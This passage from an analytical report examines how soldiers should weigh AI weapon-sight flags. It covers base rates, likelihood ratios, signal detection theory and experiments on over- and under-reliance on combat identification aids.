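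Finding that person was useful, but it did not establish who the person was. Identification often depends on facts outside the image, as with the two men holding the same rifle on the same corner. The soldier may know some of those facts, perhaps because the platoon leader said on the radio that a militia is guarding the street, or because the soldier watched the figure unload a van ten minutes earlier. Soldiers can't use this knowledge in a contest based only on pictures, so software could win the contest and still do worse than soldiers on the street. The Modern War Institute (2026) makes the related point that algorithms can exceed people in the scale at which they identify objects, "but not necessarily in accuracy".

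A detection score can't show whether the soldier or the AI is better at identifying people. Soldiers also make mistakes, especially when they are frightened or can barely see the target.

The image also has to contain more detail for each further step. Adomeit (2012), in *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, treats a weapon as one clue to whether a person is friend or foe. He showed 17 observers thermal images of a person holding one of 13 objects, from an AK-47 to a shovel, with no time limit. He estimated that an observer needs 2.5 pairs of light and dark lines across a critical size of 24 centimetres to tell whether the person is carrying anything, 3.5 to tell a type of weapon from civilian equipment, and 5 to name the object.

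Because a pair of lines needs at least two pixels, Adomeit's values correspond to about 350, 250 and 175 metres for the camera considered earlier, which has 1,280 pixels across 10 degrees. These limits are optimistic, because he calls his values preliminary and the person held every object in front of the chest. Between 175 and 350 metres, a soldier or a program might see that someone is carrying something but not be able to tell what it is.

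Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the Army's combat vehicle modernisation, told The National Interest that enemies might shoot on "detect", while US forces "shoot on 'identify'". If so, a sight that finds people in half the time doesn't halve the time a soldier needs before a justified shot, because the soldier still has to identify them.

### Two hundred people on a street

In this invented example, a soldier can see 200 people during a watch, and 4 of them are enemies, so the base rate is 2%. The sight is designed to flag enemies specifically, and it has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, both measured per person.

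Over many such watches, the sight flags an average of 3.8 of the 4 enemies (95%) and 9.8 of the 196 other people (5%). Of the 13.6 people flagged, 3.8 are enemies, so a flagged person is an enemy 28% of the time. Almost three out of four flags are on the wrong person, even though the sight is right about 95% of each group, because non-enemies far outnumber enemies.

| Invented case | Enemies flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an enemy |
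|---|---|---|---|
| 4 enemies in 200, 5% false alarms | 3.8 | 9.8 | 28% |
| 4 enemies in 200, 1% false alarms | 3.8 | 2.0 | 66% |
| 100 enemies in 200, 5% false alarms | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 4 enemies in 200, sight flags 95% of all people | 3.8 | 186.2 | 2% |

The last row is closest to the sights now on sale, judging by their makers' descriptions. A sight that flags anyone shaped like a person flags enemies and residents at the same rate, so the chance that a flagged person is an enemy stays at 2%.

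This sum is easier to do in your head with odds. Before any flag, the odds that a person is an enemy are 1 to 49. The sight is 19 times as likely to flag an enemy as to flag anyone else (95% divided by 5%). This number is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by it gives 19 to 49, which is again a 28% chance. With a false alarm rate of 1% the ratio is 95, and for a sight that flags everybody it is 1.

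How likely a flagged person is to be an enemy depends on the sight's likelihood ratio, which may hold only in the conditions where it was measured, and on the base rate, the share of people in that place who are enemies. If the sight is 19 times as likely to flag an enemy as a non-enemy, a flagged person is more likely than not to be an enemy only if more than 1 person in 20 there is an enemy. For the chance to reach 90%, about 1 in 3 must be. The same sight, running the same software, could therefore deserve a good deal of trust at an abandoned trench line and very little in a market an hour later.

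No patrol knows the base rate exactly. It might have an intelligence report, a count of people seen on earlier days, or only a feeling that the place is dangerous. But it can calculate the chance that a flagged person is an enemy for both a low guess and a high one. If the base rate is between 1% and 10%, that chance is between 16% and 68%. A decision that is defensible only near 68% depends on the guess that the base rate is near 10%.

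The same arithmetic may explain why accounts of one system can differ so widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported that early Maven software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Lawfare writes that the software's detections were incorrect more than half the time. The two figures may describe different versions or tests. But they could both be true of the same software in the same test, if the first is the share of real objects it labelled correctly and the second is the share of its detections that were wrong.

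### What a second look adds

The soldier is supposed to check each flagged person before deciding. Suppose the soldier says "enemy" for 80% of enemies and 10% of other people, and that the soldier's mistakes are unrelated to the sight's. The soldier then confirms 3.04 of the 3.8 flagged enemies and wrongly confirms 0.98 of the 9.8 other flagged people. A person flagged by the sight and confirmed by the soldier is an enemy 76% of the time, up from 28% for the flag alone.

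That calculation assumes that the sight's errors and the soldier's errors are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt this. People the sight wrongly flags are more likely than others on the street to be holding a pipe or crouching in poor light, which also makes them the hardest for a soldier to judge. If the soldier mistakes 40% of the falsely flagged people for enemies instead of 10%, the wrong confirmations rise from 0.98 to 3.92. The chance that a person is an enemy when the sight and the soldier agree then falls from 76% to 44%, which is less than even.

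To reveal the problem, a tester has to count the soldier's mistakes on falsely flagged people separately. An ordinary test would miss it, because a soldier who mistakes 40% of the 9.8 falsely flagged people and 8.4% of the other 186.2 non-enemies for enemies still has an overall false alarm rate of 10%.

The flag is also less informative where the soldier wants help if false alarms are more common among people who look armed. Suppose that 16 of the 196 non-enemies are carrying long tools, and that the sight wrongly flags half of them but only 1% of the other 180. That makes 8 + 1.8 = 9.8 false alarms, as before, so the overall false alarm rate is still 5%. If all 4 enemies carry rifles, 20 people on the street are carrying something long, and 20% of them are enemies. A flag on one of these people raises the chance that they are an enemy only to 32%. The advertised 5% is the wrong rate to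 use for the figure in the doorway at dusk, because it is an average mostly over people nobody would have suspected.

*Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (Deza, Surana and Eckstein, 2019) tested how well human and machine judgments combine. In the experiment, 120 observers searched computer-made outdoor scenes for armed people. Each scene contained 20 people, on average about one of them armed. In some sessions a detector drew coloured boxes around people, with red for a possible foe. The boxes led observers to call fewer unarmed people targets. But comparisons of the second sessions found no significant change in how well observers told armed from unarmed people overall, and those who had started with a lower hit rate than the detector did no better with its help than the detector did alone. An observer and the detector together should have done better than either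 alone if their errors had been independent and the observer had weighed both sources well. The observers were not under fire, and they were looking for weapons, which is easier than looking for enemies.

A machine's mistakes can also make people worse at finding targets. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports an experiment in which 12 observers looked for a missile launcher in radar images, half of which had four boxes marking possible targets. On average, the boxes made observers more confident, but not more accurate or faster. When all four boxes were wrong, observers did worse than they did without any boxes. Radar images from an aircraft differ greatly from a street seen through a rifle sight, so the size of the effect may not be the same, but the experiment is direct evidence against treating the shooter's second look as independent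 of the flag.

A second look is worth more when it brings in new information. The Army's ATLAS prototype for vehicle gunners sends the soldier a picture of each possible target, as John Graybeal of the C5ISR Center explained in The National Interest. Selecting the picture turns the soldier's sensor towards the object. A soldier who examines only the picture sees any blur that misled the software. The live view adds movement, and a report from another soldier at a different angle adds information the first sensor didn't record.

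### What a missing flag shows

In the first invented case, 186.4 people have no flag and 0.2 of them are enemies, or about 1 in 930, compared with 1 in 50 before the sight was switched on. A missing flag is therefore useful evidence that someone is not an enemy, if the hit rate is 95%. On a battlefield where half the people are enemies, the same sight leaves 5 enemies among every 100 unflagged people, which is too many for a soldier to safely ignore.

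The hit rate is also the number most likely to be wrong in new conditions. If it fell to 44%, as it did for *YOLOatr* at the unfamiliar distance, the sight would miss 2.24 of the 4 enemies. An unflagged person would then be an enemy 1.2% of the time, compared with 2% before the sight was switched on, so the missing flag would be only weak evidence that the person is not an enemy.

Misses, like false alarms, are unevenly spread. Suppose 100 enemies appear over many such watches, 90 in the open and 10 behind cover. The sight flags 89 of the first group and 6 of the second, which gives the advertised 95%. But it misses 4 in 10 of the enemies behind cover, who may be the ones taking aim. If the sight doesn't flag a person behind rubble, the odds that the person is an enemy fall by a little more than half, rather than by the factor of 19 that the overall rates suggest.

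A missing flag does not mark someone as a friend, since a sight that flags enemies should leave both friendly soldiers and civilians unmarked. If the sight is meant to flag people in general, a missing flag on someone the soldier can plainly see is a detection failure and has no bearing on whose side that person is on. Other evidence can also easily outweigh a missing flag. For example, a soldier who sees a muzzle flash pointed at the platoon learns far more from the flash than from the missing flag.

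### How much evidence is enough

The sums so far give a probability but not the threshold at which a soldier should answer "enemy". Psychologists and radar engineers use signal detection theory to study decisions under uncertainty. The theory distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well the observer tells enemies from others, and the response criterion, which is how much evidence the observer requires before saying "enemy".

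The theory treats each person in view as producing some amount of evidence, a single number that tends to be higher for enemies. The numbers for enemies and for others form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in units of their spread. Deza and colleagues use the standard formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

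Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64 and 5% becomes −1.64. The hypothetical sight has a d′ of 3.29. The hypothetical soldier, with 80% hits and 10% false alarms, has a d′ of 2.12.

Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error and increases the other, without changing d′. The maker of the invented sight could cut its false alarm rate from 5% to 1% by raising the criterion, but the hit rate would drop from 95% to about 83%. Keeping 95% hits with 1% false alarms, as in the second row of the street table, takes a better detector, with a d′ of 3.97. A buyer who is offered fewer false alarms should find out whether the maker has improved the detector or only raised the criterion.

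The best criterion depends on the base rate and on how bad each error is. Someone who answers "enemy" risks a false alarm, and the expected cost is the chance that the person is not an enemy times the cost of that mistake. Someone who answers "not an enemy" risks a miss, and the expected cost is the chance that the person is an enemy times the cost of a miss. "Enemy" is the better answer only when its expected cost is lower. If correct answers cost nothing, that happens when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds:

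(non-enemies ÷ enemies) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

On the invented street, the first part is 196 divided by 4, or 49. If both errors are equally bad, the evidence must be at least 49 times as likely if the person is an enemy as if they are not. If shooting a bystander is ten times as bad as letting an enemy go, the ratio must be at least 490. The flag alone gives a ratio of 19. An independent second look multiplies this by 8 (80% divided by 10%), for a total of 152. If the second look is fooled by 40% of the falsely flagged, it only doubles the flag's ratio, to 38.

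| Evidence that the person is an enemy | Likelihood ratio | Errors equally bad (49 needed) | Wrong shot ten times as bad (490 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 19 | Too little | Too little |
| Flag and independent second look | 152 | Enough | Too little |
| Flag and second look with shared errors | 38 | Too little | Too little |

The sight and the shooter should use different criteria, because a false flag may take a second of the soldier's attention, while a mistaken shot can kill someone. The invented sight's threshold is the best one for this street if missing an enemy is 49 times as bad as drawing a needless box. That could be a sensible choice for a device that only suggests where to look. But a soldier who fired whenever it flagged someone would be treating a missed enemy as 49 times as bad as a dead bystander.

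The formula allows only two answers, but a soldier can often wait, move or ask someone on the radio, and waiting is valuable when the next few seconds will bring new evidence. The formula also requires a number for how much worse it is to kill a bystander than to spare an enemy who may then kill a comrade. People will disagree about that number, and whether the law sets one is a separate matter. Soldiers also don't necessarily shift their criterion as the formula requires. In practice, the formula is useful for showing whether a fact should make a soldier require more or less evidence. The soldier should require more when fewer of the people in view are enemies or when a wrong shot would do more harm.

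### The figures an evaluator should ask for

*Enhancing Evaluation Methods for Infrared Small-Target Detection in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) warns that a curve of hit rate against false alarm rate is unreliable unless the tester defines both rates accurately. The requests below therefore begin with definitions.

- **What counted as a target, and what as a non-target.** If the targets were "persons", the results have no bearing on enemies. The non-targets should include people who are easy to mistake for targets. Krapels, Driggers and colleagues (2005), in *Handheld threat object identification performance of 2D visible imagery*, mixed weapons with possible confusers, such as a hand grenade and a mobile phone.

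- **The hit rate and the false alarm rate per person, at the threshold the sight will actually use.** Some researchers instead divide the area of the false boxes by the area of the image, and *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* cautions that this can undercount small false alarms. A false box of 12 by 44 pixels, about the size of a person at 300 metres, fills less than 0.06% of an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels. A sight could wrongly flag one bystander in every single frame and still have a "false alarm rate" of 0.06%.

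- **The number of false flags in a typical view.** In a 1986 radar study that See and colleagues review, operators picked out 67% of targets without help and 90% with a cueing system that made one false alarm per image. With three false alarms per image they were back at 67%.

- **Separate results for each distance, light level and degree of concealment**, including places and distances that were not in the training images.

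- **How many different people were in the test.** Getting 49 out of 50 right is 98%, but a true rate of 89% could plausibly produce that result. A test with no false alarms on 100 bystanders is compatible with a true rate of 3%, at which a flagged person on the invented street would be an enemy only 39% of the time. A thousand frames of the same man count as one man.

- **The share of enemies among the people in the test.** Makers may report "precision", the share of flags that were correct. It is the figure a shooter wants, but it holds only for the test's own base rate: the invented sight has a precision of 28% on the street and 95% where half the people are enemies.

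- **Results for soldiers alone, the sight alone, and soldiers using the sight**, on the same scenes and with the same time to decide. The tester should report separately how often soldiers say "enemy" for people the sight has wrongly flagged, and how often they find the enemies it has missed.

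## Whether soldiers rely on an aid as much as its accuracy deserves

A soldier who knows a sight's error rates exactly can still give its flags too much or too little weight. Suppose a soldier correctly identifies 70% of distant figures at dusk without help. When the soldier and an aid disagree, the soldier should usually accept the aid's answer if it is right 90% of the time, but not if it is right only 55% of the time. A soldier who sides with both aids equally often is relying too much on the less accurate one, too little on the more accurate one, or both.

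Researchers call these errors over-reliance and under-reliance, or misuse and disuse. Few experiments have measured them in people doing a rifleman's job, and most of those experiments tested transponder aids, which label a target as "friend" or "unknown". The US Army began developing such aids for ground troops after the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire killed 35 Americans.

### Students looking for camouflaged soldiers

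Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues wrote *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001) to predict how soldiers would use transponders, but the task they gave participants was closer to judging a flag on an image. They showed 91 college students pictures of the terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and asked whether each picture contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also answered and was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

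These three aids deserve very different levels of trust. If each aid is wrong equally often on pictures with and without a soldier, a "soldier present" answer multiplies the odds that a soldier is there by 9 when it comes from the 90% aid, by 3 from the 75% aid, and by only 1.5 from the 60% aid.

The students were not especially sensitive to how reliable the aid was. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, summarises the study (giving the best aid's accuracy as 100%) and reports that over-reliance exceeded under-reliance even when the aid was very inaccurate. Dzindolet and colleagues thought automation bias, excessive trust or a lack of motivation might explain this.

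Low motivation is a serious possibility, because a student loses nothing by wrongly agreeing with a computer about a photograph. It is also hard to tell from the errors alone why students made them, since a picture that misleads the aid may be difficult, and a student might have got it wrong without help. Dzindolet and colleagues called for further work in a more realistic and stressful setting, where mistakes had consequences.

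### Twelve soldiers firing live ammunition

Kogler, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, tested this at an outdoor firing range in Maryland. Twelve military police aged 19 to 25, all rated "marksman" or better, fired live rounds from an M16A2 rifle at pop-up silhouettes 75 to 200 metres away. In each run, ten silhouettes wore a tiger-stripe camouflage that marked them as enemies, and five wore the standard US pattern. Each silhouette stayed up for three or four seconds or until a bullet hit it. The participants wore tinted goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and the darkest pair approximated the light at dusk.

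When the soldier pressed a switch on the rifle, a headset played "friend" or "unknown". One version of the aid recognised all five friends and another recognised three of the five, which Kogler called 60% reliability. Neither version ever played "friend" for an enemy. The soldiers also did runs without the aid, and before each run Kogler told them which version they had.

| Light through the goggles | Friends fired at, no aid | With the 60% aid | With the perfect aid |
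|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 10% | 22 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 2% | 41 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The 60% aid cut the number of friends fired at from 83 to 38, but the improvement was statistically significant only when soldiers wore the darkest goggles. With or without an aid, soldiers did not fire at about one enemy in ten.

Kogler concludes that soldiers in poor light relied on the 60% aid and therefore shot friends it had failed to recognise, which he treats as misuse. His table of individual results allows a milder reading, that soldiers did only slightly worse with the friends the aid missed than they would have done by eye alone. With this aid, no soldier fired at more than two friends in a run, which is the number it failed to recognise. With the perfect aid, no soldier fired after hearing "friend". So all 38 friends fired at with the 60% aid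 were probably among the 72 that got the answer "unknown", although Kogler does not report this. If so, the soldiers fired at 53% of the unrecognised friends, compared with 46% of all friends when they had no aid.

If the soldiers had relied completely on the 60% aid, they would have fired at every "unknown", including 24 friends at each light level. With the clearest goggles, they fired at 9 of those 24 friends, so they either overruled the aid for the other 15 or were too slow to fire. With the darkest goggles, they fired at 17. Their reliance grew, as it should, when their own eyesight became less useful.

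Whether soldiers relied on the aid too much depends on how bad it is to shoot a friend compared with letting an enemy go. In each run with the 60% aid, 12 targets were labelled "unknown" and 10 of them were enemies, so the label raised the chance of an enemy from 67% to 83%. A soldier who could see almost nothing should have fired at these targets if the two mistakes were equally bad, but held fire if shooting a friend was ten times as bad. Kogler instructed soldiers to shoot all threats on sight and to minimise shots at friends, which doesn't settle how to weigh one mistake against the other.

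Soldiers also differed in ways the totals don't show. In the darkest goggles without an aid, the tenth participant fired at no friends and didn't fire at two enemies. With the 60% aid, the same soldier fired at every enemy and at both unrecognised friends. The soldier did only one run in each condition, so the change may be chance, but a careful shooter who started to fire on "unknown" would produce the same pattern.

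After each run, the soldiers estimated how much of their decision had rested on their eyes and how much on the aid. Averaged over the two versions of the aid, they credited it with a little under half in the clearest goggles and more than four fifths in the darkest. The difference between versions was smaller. They credited the perfect aid with roughly 70% and the 60%-accurate aid with roughly 60%. With only 12 soldiers, that gap could be chance, but the experiment could also easily have missed a real difference.

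Two features of the test may have made the aids look better than they were. There were no civilians, so "unknown" could mean only an enemy or an unrecognised friend. Kogler also moved the targets only after every third run, so each soldier saw the same layout with all three versions. In two of the three layouts, the 60% aid came after the perfect one, by which time a soldier with a good memory already knew which positions held friends.

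The aids did not seem to slow the soldiers down, even though querying a target took 1.9 seconds on average. Soldiers fired their first shot at an enemy after 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 seconds without. The targets dropped out of sight so soon that slow decisions would mainly have led soldiers to let enemies go without firing, but they did not do this more often with an aid.

### Two aids that were both called 60% reliable

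Kogler took his 60% level from the earlier study, but the number means something different in each. Dzindolet and colleagues' least accurate aid gave the right answer for about 60% of the pictures. A coin toss would have been right for half, so a sensible student would have given the aid very little weight.

Kogler's aid recognised 60% of friends. Its "friend" answers were always right, so they deserved complete trust. It answered "unknown" for every enemy and the other 40% of friends, so that answer multiplied the odds that a target was an enemy by 2.5. If "unknown" counts as the right answer for an enemy, the aid was right about 87% of targets.

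The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Students who followed a 60% aid probably relied on it too much, while soldiers who followed Kogler's aid were often right to do so. Anyone who tells soldiers that a sight is "60% reliable" should say which answers the figure applies to, because a soldier may need to trust one answer and doubt the other.

### A light on the rifle and a map in the hand

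In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) compared two ways of telling a rifleman where friends are. Their 24 volunteers were staff and students at a Canadian defence laboratory or recruits from local universities, not chosen for being soldiers. Each guarded a checkpoint in a modified computer game while figures crossed the view one at a time. The volunteers had to tell friends from enemies by weapon, uniform, walk and whether the rifle was raised. The researchers sent a friend and an enemy along each route so that clothing and behaviour were the only clues.

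One aid was a box on the rifle that lit up blue when the shooter queried a friend, and the other was a hand-held map that marked friendly soldiers with blue dots. Participants fired at a larger share of enemies and a smaller share of friends with either aid than with none. The two aids did not differ significantly on either measure.

The aids did differ in how they affected participants' readiness to fire. Without an aid, participants leaned towards holding fire. The rifle light nearly removed this tendency, and with the map they leaned towards firing. These results may not be good evidence about soldiers in general, because the researchers had tried to make participants less cautious. Volunteers in pilot studies had worried so much about shooting their own side that the researchers added a story about enemies on their way to attack an orphanage.

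Bryant and Smith then made the map less accurate in a second experiment, in which 24 volunteers used it for four blocks of trials. The dots moved in real time in the first and last blocks but lagged by 10 seconds in the middle two. With that lag, a friend walking at 1.4 metres a second would be 14 metres from the dot. The researchers mentioned the lag only before the third block.

With the lag, participants still fired at more than 90% of enemies, but they fired at significantly more friends, whether or not they knew about the lag. They improved again once the dots moved in real time. This looks like over-reliance, since those who knew the map was out of date could have judged by uniform and weapon.

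The experiment is weaker evidence about the warning itself. The block without a warning always came first, so some participants may already have noticed the lag, and others may have formed habits that the warning did not break. A shooter who is told that the dots are 10 seconds old also still has the harder task of working out where each friendly soldier has gone.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

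In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested the effect of telling people how reliable an aid is. Their 24 participants identified simulated targets with and without a rifle-mounted aid whose reliability varied. The researchers told only half of the participants how reliable it was.

Reliance on an aid is difficult to measure. Wang and colleagues compared each participant's response criterion (how much evidence they needed to answer "enemy") with and without the aid. The more a participant relies on the aid's answer, the further the criterion moves, and if the answer has no influence, it doesn't move. Counting how often people agree with the aid doesn't work well, because a person and an aid can reach the right answer independently.

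An invented case shows how far the soldier's criterion should move. A soldier faces 100 enemies and 100 friends, and has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 when judging by eye. Shooting a friend and failing to shoot an enemy are equally bad. The aid labels every enemy and some friends "unknown". It labels the remaining friends "friend", and the soldier doesn't shoot at them. The best criterion for the "unknowns" is the number of friends among them divided by the number of enemies.

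| Aid | Friends given "unknown" | Likelihood ratio required to fire | Enemies fired at | Friends fired at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (all 100) | 1 | 84 | 16 |
| "Unknown" is an enemy 60% of the time | 67 | 0.67 | 89 | 14 |
| "Unknown" is an enemy 80% of the time | 25 | 0.25 | 95 | 9 |

A soldier who relies on each aid as much as it deserves will lower the criterion slightly for the weaker aid and much more for the stronger one. Lowering it equally for both would mean relying on aids in general, regardless of how good each one was.

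With the better aid, the soldier shoots fewer friends in total, but fires at about 38% of the friends the aid fails to recognise, compared with 16% of friends when there is no aid. This follows from using a good aid well when shooting a friend and failing to shoot an enemy are equally bad, so it isn't over-reliance. It also means that a friend the aid can't recognise because of a flat battery is safer among soldiers whose aid often fails than among those whose aid nearly always works.

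Wang and colleagues found that participants adjusted their criteria to the aid's reliability more appropriately when they were told what it was. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 12 people, and participants may not have reached the best criterion even with this information. But the comparison is a cleaner test of disclosure than Bryant and Smith's because it had a control group that received no information.

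The kind of information may also explain why only one of the disclosures helped. People who are given a percentage can judge how far to trust an "unknown" and immediately adjust how ready they are to fire. People who are told about a lag have a reason to doubt the map but no way to correct it.

Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of a Canadian defence research project, summarises three experiments on how people rely on such aids. People's trust in an aid did not necessarily match its reliability, but that trust guided how they used it. In the third experiment, people relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability was shown within the aid's own display than when it was shown separately.

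### A sight that flags one side more often than the other

Later Canadian research tested flags instead of transponders. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (2017), Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson had 28 soldiers search for human targets in an immersive simulator, by day and by night, and identify them as friendly or hostile. The soldiers did this sometimes with flags from a simulated detector and sometimes without. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, an article on this research, noted that no such aid for individual soldiers was then ready to deploy.

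The flags improved detection and helped most at night. In the interview with Motherboard, Jamieson argued that a tool that helps soldiers decide who is a target would also benefit civilians. His argument depends on how flags affect identification.

To study that, the researchers made the detector flag one side more often than the other in some sessions. A flag marked only a possible target, but if the detector flags enemies twice as often as friends, a flag is also evidence that the person is an enemy. Soldiers should then need less other evidence before calling a flagged person hostile, and more if the detector flags friends more often.

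The soldiers shifted their criterion in the right direction, but by less than was optimal. Psychologists call this pattern "sluggish beta", after β, the symbol in signal detection theory for the likelihood ratio a person requires. It is a form of under-reliance, because the soldiers did not make full use of the information the flag provided.

Its consequences depend on whether the detector flags enemies or friends more often. In the invented cases below, the sight has flagged 300 people at night, when a soldier has a sensitivity of only 1. It flags enemies twice as often as friends in the first three rows, and the reverse in the last three. The soldier either ignores this imbalance, moves the criterion halfway (on a logarithmic scale) to the point where total mistakes are lowest, or moves it all the way there.

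| People flagged | Soldier's criterion | Enemies let go | Friends called enemies | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 enemies, 100 friends | Unchanged | 62 | 31 | 93 |
| 200 enemies, 100 friends | Moved halfway | 40 | 44 | 84 |
| 200 enemies, 100 friends | Moved fully | 23 | 58 | 81 |
| 100 enemies, 200 friends | Unchanged | 31 | 62 | 93 |
| 100 enemies, 200 friends | Moved halfway | 44 | 40 | 84 |
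| 100 enemies, 200 friends | Moved fully | 58 | 23 | 81 |

A soldier who moves only halfway makes just three more mistakes in either case. But when the sight favours enemies, that soldier correctly identifies 14 friends whom the "best" soldier would have called enemies, and many commanders would prefer this. When the sight favours friends, moving only halfway means mistaking 17 more friends for enemies than necessary.

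The second case may be closer to how a real sight performs. Suppose a sight flags 90% of the residents on a street, because they walk about openly, but only 45% of the fighters, because they hide. A flag then halves the odds that a person is a fighter. If 2% of the people on the street are fighters, about 1% of the flagged people are. A soldier would have to treat the flag as slight evidence that the person is not a fighter, which is difficult when the flag is a box drawn by a weapon sight.

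Reiner and colleagues suggest telling soldiers about such a bias when it is known. The maker of the sights now on sale would first have to measure it, by reporting separate hit rates for people who behave like fighters and people who behave like residents.

### How far these results apply to image-based sights

In all of these experiments the researchers controlled the aid, so they knew when it would be wrong. Kogler, for example, decided in advance how many friends the aid would fail to recognise. A real transponder usually fails for reasons unrelated to how a person looks, such as a flat battery, so the soldier's eyes provide an independent check. This may be why Kogler's soldiers held fire on 15 of the 24 unrecognised friends in good light.

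With an image-based sight, the blur or long pipe that causes the software's error can also mislead the soldier, so Kogler's results probably overstate how well a shooter will correct a false flag.

Reliability was also stable within a run, so people who were told a percentage could count on it. But a detector's accuracy changes with the scene. Suppose a sight's flags are right 95% of the time by day and 70% at dusk, and four fifths of the maker's test took place by day. The maker can truthfully tell soldiers that the flags are right 90% of the time. A soldier who relies on the sight as much as that figure justifies will rely on it slightly too little by day and far too much at dusk.

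Bryant and Smith's lagging map comes closest to this problem, because its accuracy dropped partway through the session. Participants did not adapt well to the lag, even though it was constant and they knew about it in the second lagging block. It would be unwise to expect better from a soldier whose sight loses accuracy gradually and without warning as the light fades.

The experiments differ most from present sights in what the aid's answer means. The transponders indicated a person's side, and the experiments had only two sides, so a soldier could treat "unknown" as "probably an enemy" and usually be right. Present sights appear to flag people on any side. A soldier who learned to respond to "unknown" on a range like Kogler's, where two targets in three were enemies, would be badly prepared for a flag on a street, where most people are residents.

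### Learning a sight's accuracy by using it

Without a reliable figure from the maker, soldiers have to judge the sight from experience, which takes many flags. Suppose a soldier checks 20 flags and finds three mistakes or fewer. A sight that is right 90% of the time will do this well in 87% of such trials, but one that is right only 75% of the time will do so in 23%. After 100 checked flags the two would be hard to confuse, since the better sight would make about 10 mistakes and the worse one about 25. The soldier would need another 100 flags to judge the sight at dusk, and more for rain or a longer distance.

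Checking flags is also harder on a street than on a range. A soldier who fires at a distant figure may never learn who it was, and may never notice a person the sight failed to flag. The soldier therefore learns mainly from flags that were easy to check, many of them on people who were close and clearly visible. A sight works best in those conditions, so a soldier who judges those flags correctly can still come to trust the sight too much.

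People's use of an aid also depends on the kind of error it makes, not just how often it is right. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, found this in two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants. Forecasting weather is very different from identifying people under fire, so the size of any effect may not carry over. But the kind of error could matter in a gunsight too. A soldier can see the mistake when a sight flags a coat or a stove pipe, but will not easily notice when it misses a person. Of two sights that are right equally often, the soldier may well put more trust in the one that misses people, and stop searching the places where it has drawn no box.

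Instructors can remove part of this difficulty on a range, because they know who every target is and can show soldiers afterwards which people the sight missed and which flags were false. But practice in good light would teach soldiers only how the sight performs in good light, and the soldiers in Kogler's study reported relying on their aid most when they could see least.

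## What pushes a shooter to defer to the sight

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army paper by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes two kinds of mistake that it causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice without weighing what else they know, as when a soldier shoots a resident because the sight drew a box around him. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them, as when a soldier ignores a window that has no box in it.

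They attribute much of the bias to people's wish to save mental effort. That explains a student who agrees with a computer about a photograph better than it explains a soldier who may die if the computer is wrong. But soldiers work under pressures that students don't, and some could make a flag harder to resist. To test one of these pressures, an experimenter would vary it, keep the flags the same, and count how often people follow the wrong flags. Most of the experiments below did only part of this.

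### Poor visibility

In Kogler's test with darkened goggles, the aid was a voice in a headset. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) used a display much closer to a gunsight's. Thirty-six active-duty soldiers took part in virtual reality, but the analysis covers 29, mainly because the researchers removed data from those who felt unwell or grew drowsy.

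In each trial, a simulated soldier walked towards the participant along a street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether the figure was friendly or an enemy, while watching nearby windows for a civilian. The researchers blended the two patterns to make some uniforms ambiguous. A box always surrounded the figure. In some sessions the display also showed a live estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots.

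The clearest differences appeared with unblended uniforms. The table gives the estimated share of each answer that was wrong.

| Starting distance | Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Box only | 10% | 34% |
| 50 m | Box and bar | 10% | 27% |
| 50 m | Box and dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 m | Box only | 18% | 38% |
| 75 m | Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
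| 75 m | Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

When the sight showed only a box, soldiers were more cautious about answering "enemy" than "friendly", so their "enemy" answers were wrong less often. Gardony and colleagues think this caution comes from training to avoid friendly fire. For targets that started at 75 metres, adding a bar showing the threat estimate removed this caution. With the bar, about four in ten of the figures that soldiers called enemies were friendly.

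Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust such an estimate more when the target is hard to see. If so, they trusted it more when they had less reason to, because the simulated estimate was least accurate when the figure was far away and improved as the figure approached. A real sight would probably also be least accurate at a distance.

The result is less secure than the table suggests. Across all uniforms and distances, there was little evidence that the type of display affected errors. The researchers compared "enemy" with "friendly" answers within each display, but did not directly test whether the bar or the dots produced more wrong "enemy" answers than the box. The plausible range for the dots, 20 to 47%, overlaps the range for the box, 6 to 34%. The printed range for the bar, 1 to 22%, can't be right because it does not contain the estimate of 39%. The same range appears beside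 the estimate for the plain box at 50 metres, so it may be a copying error.

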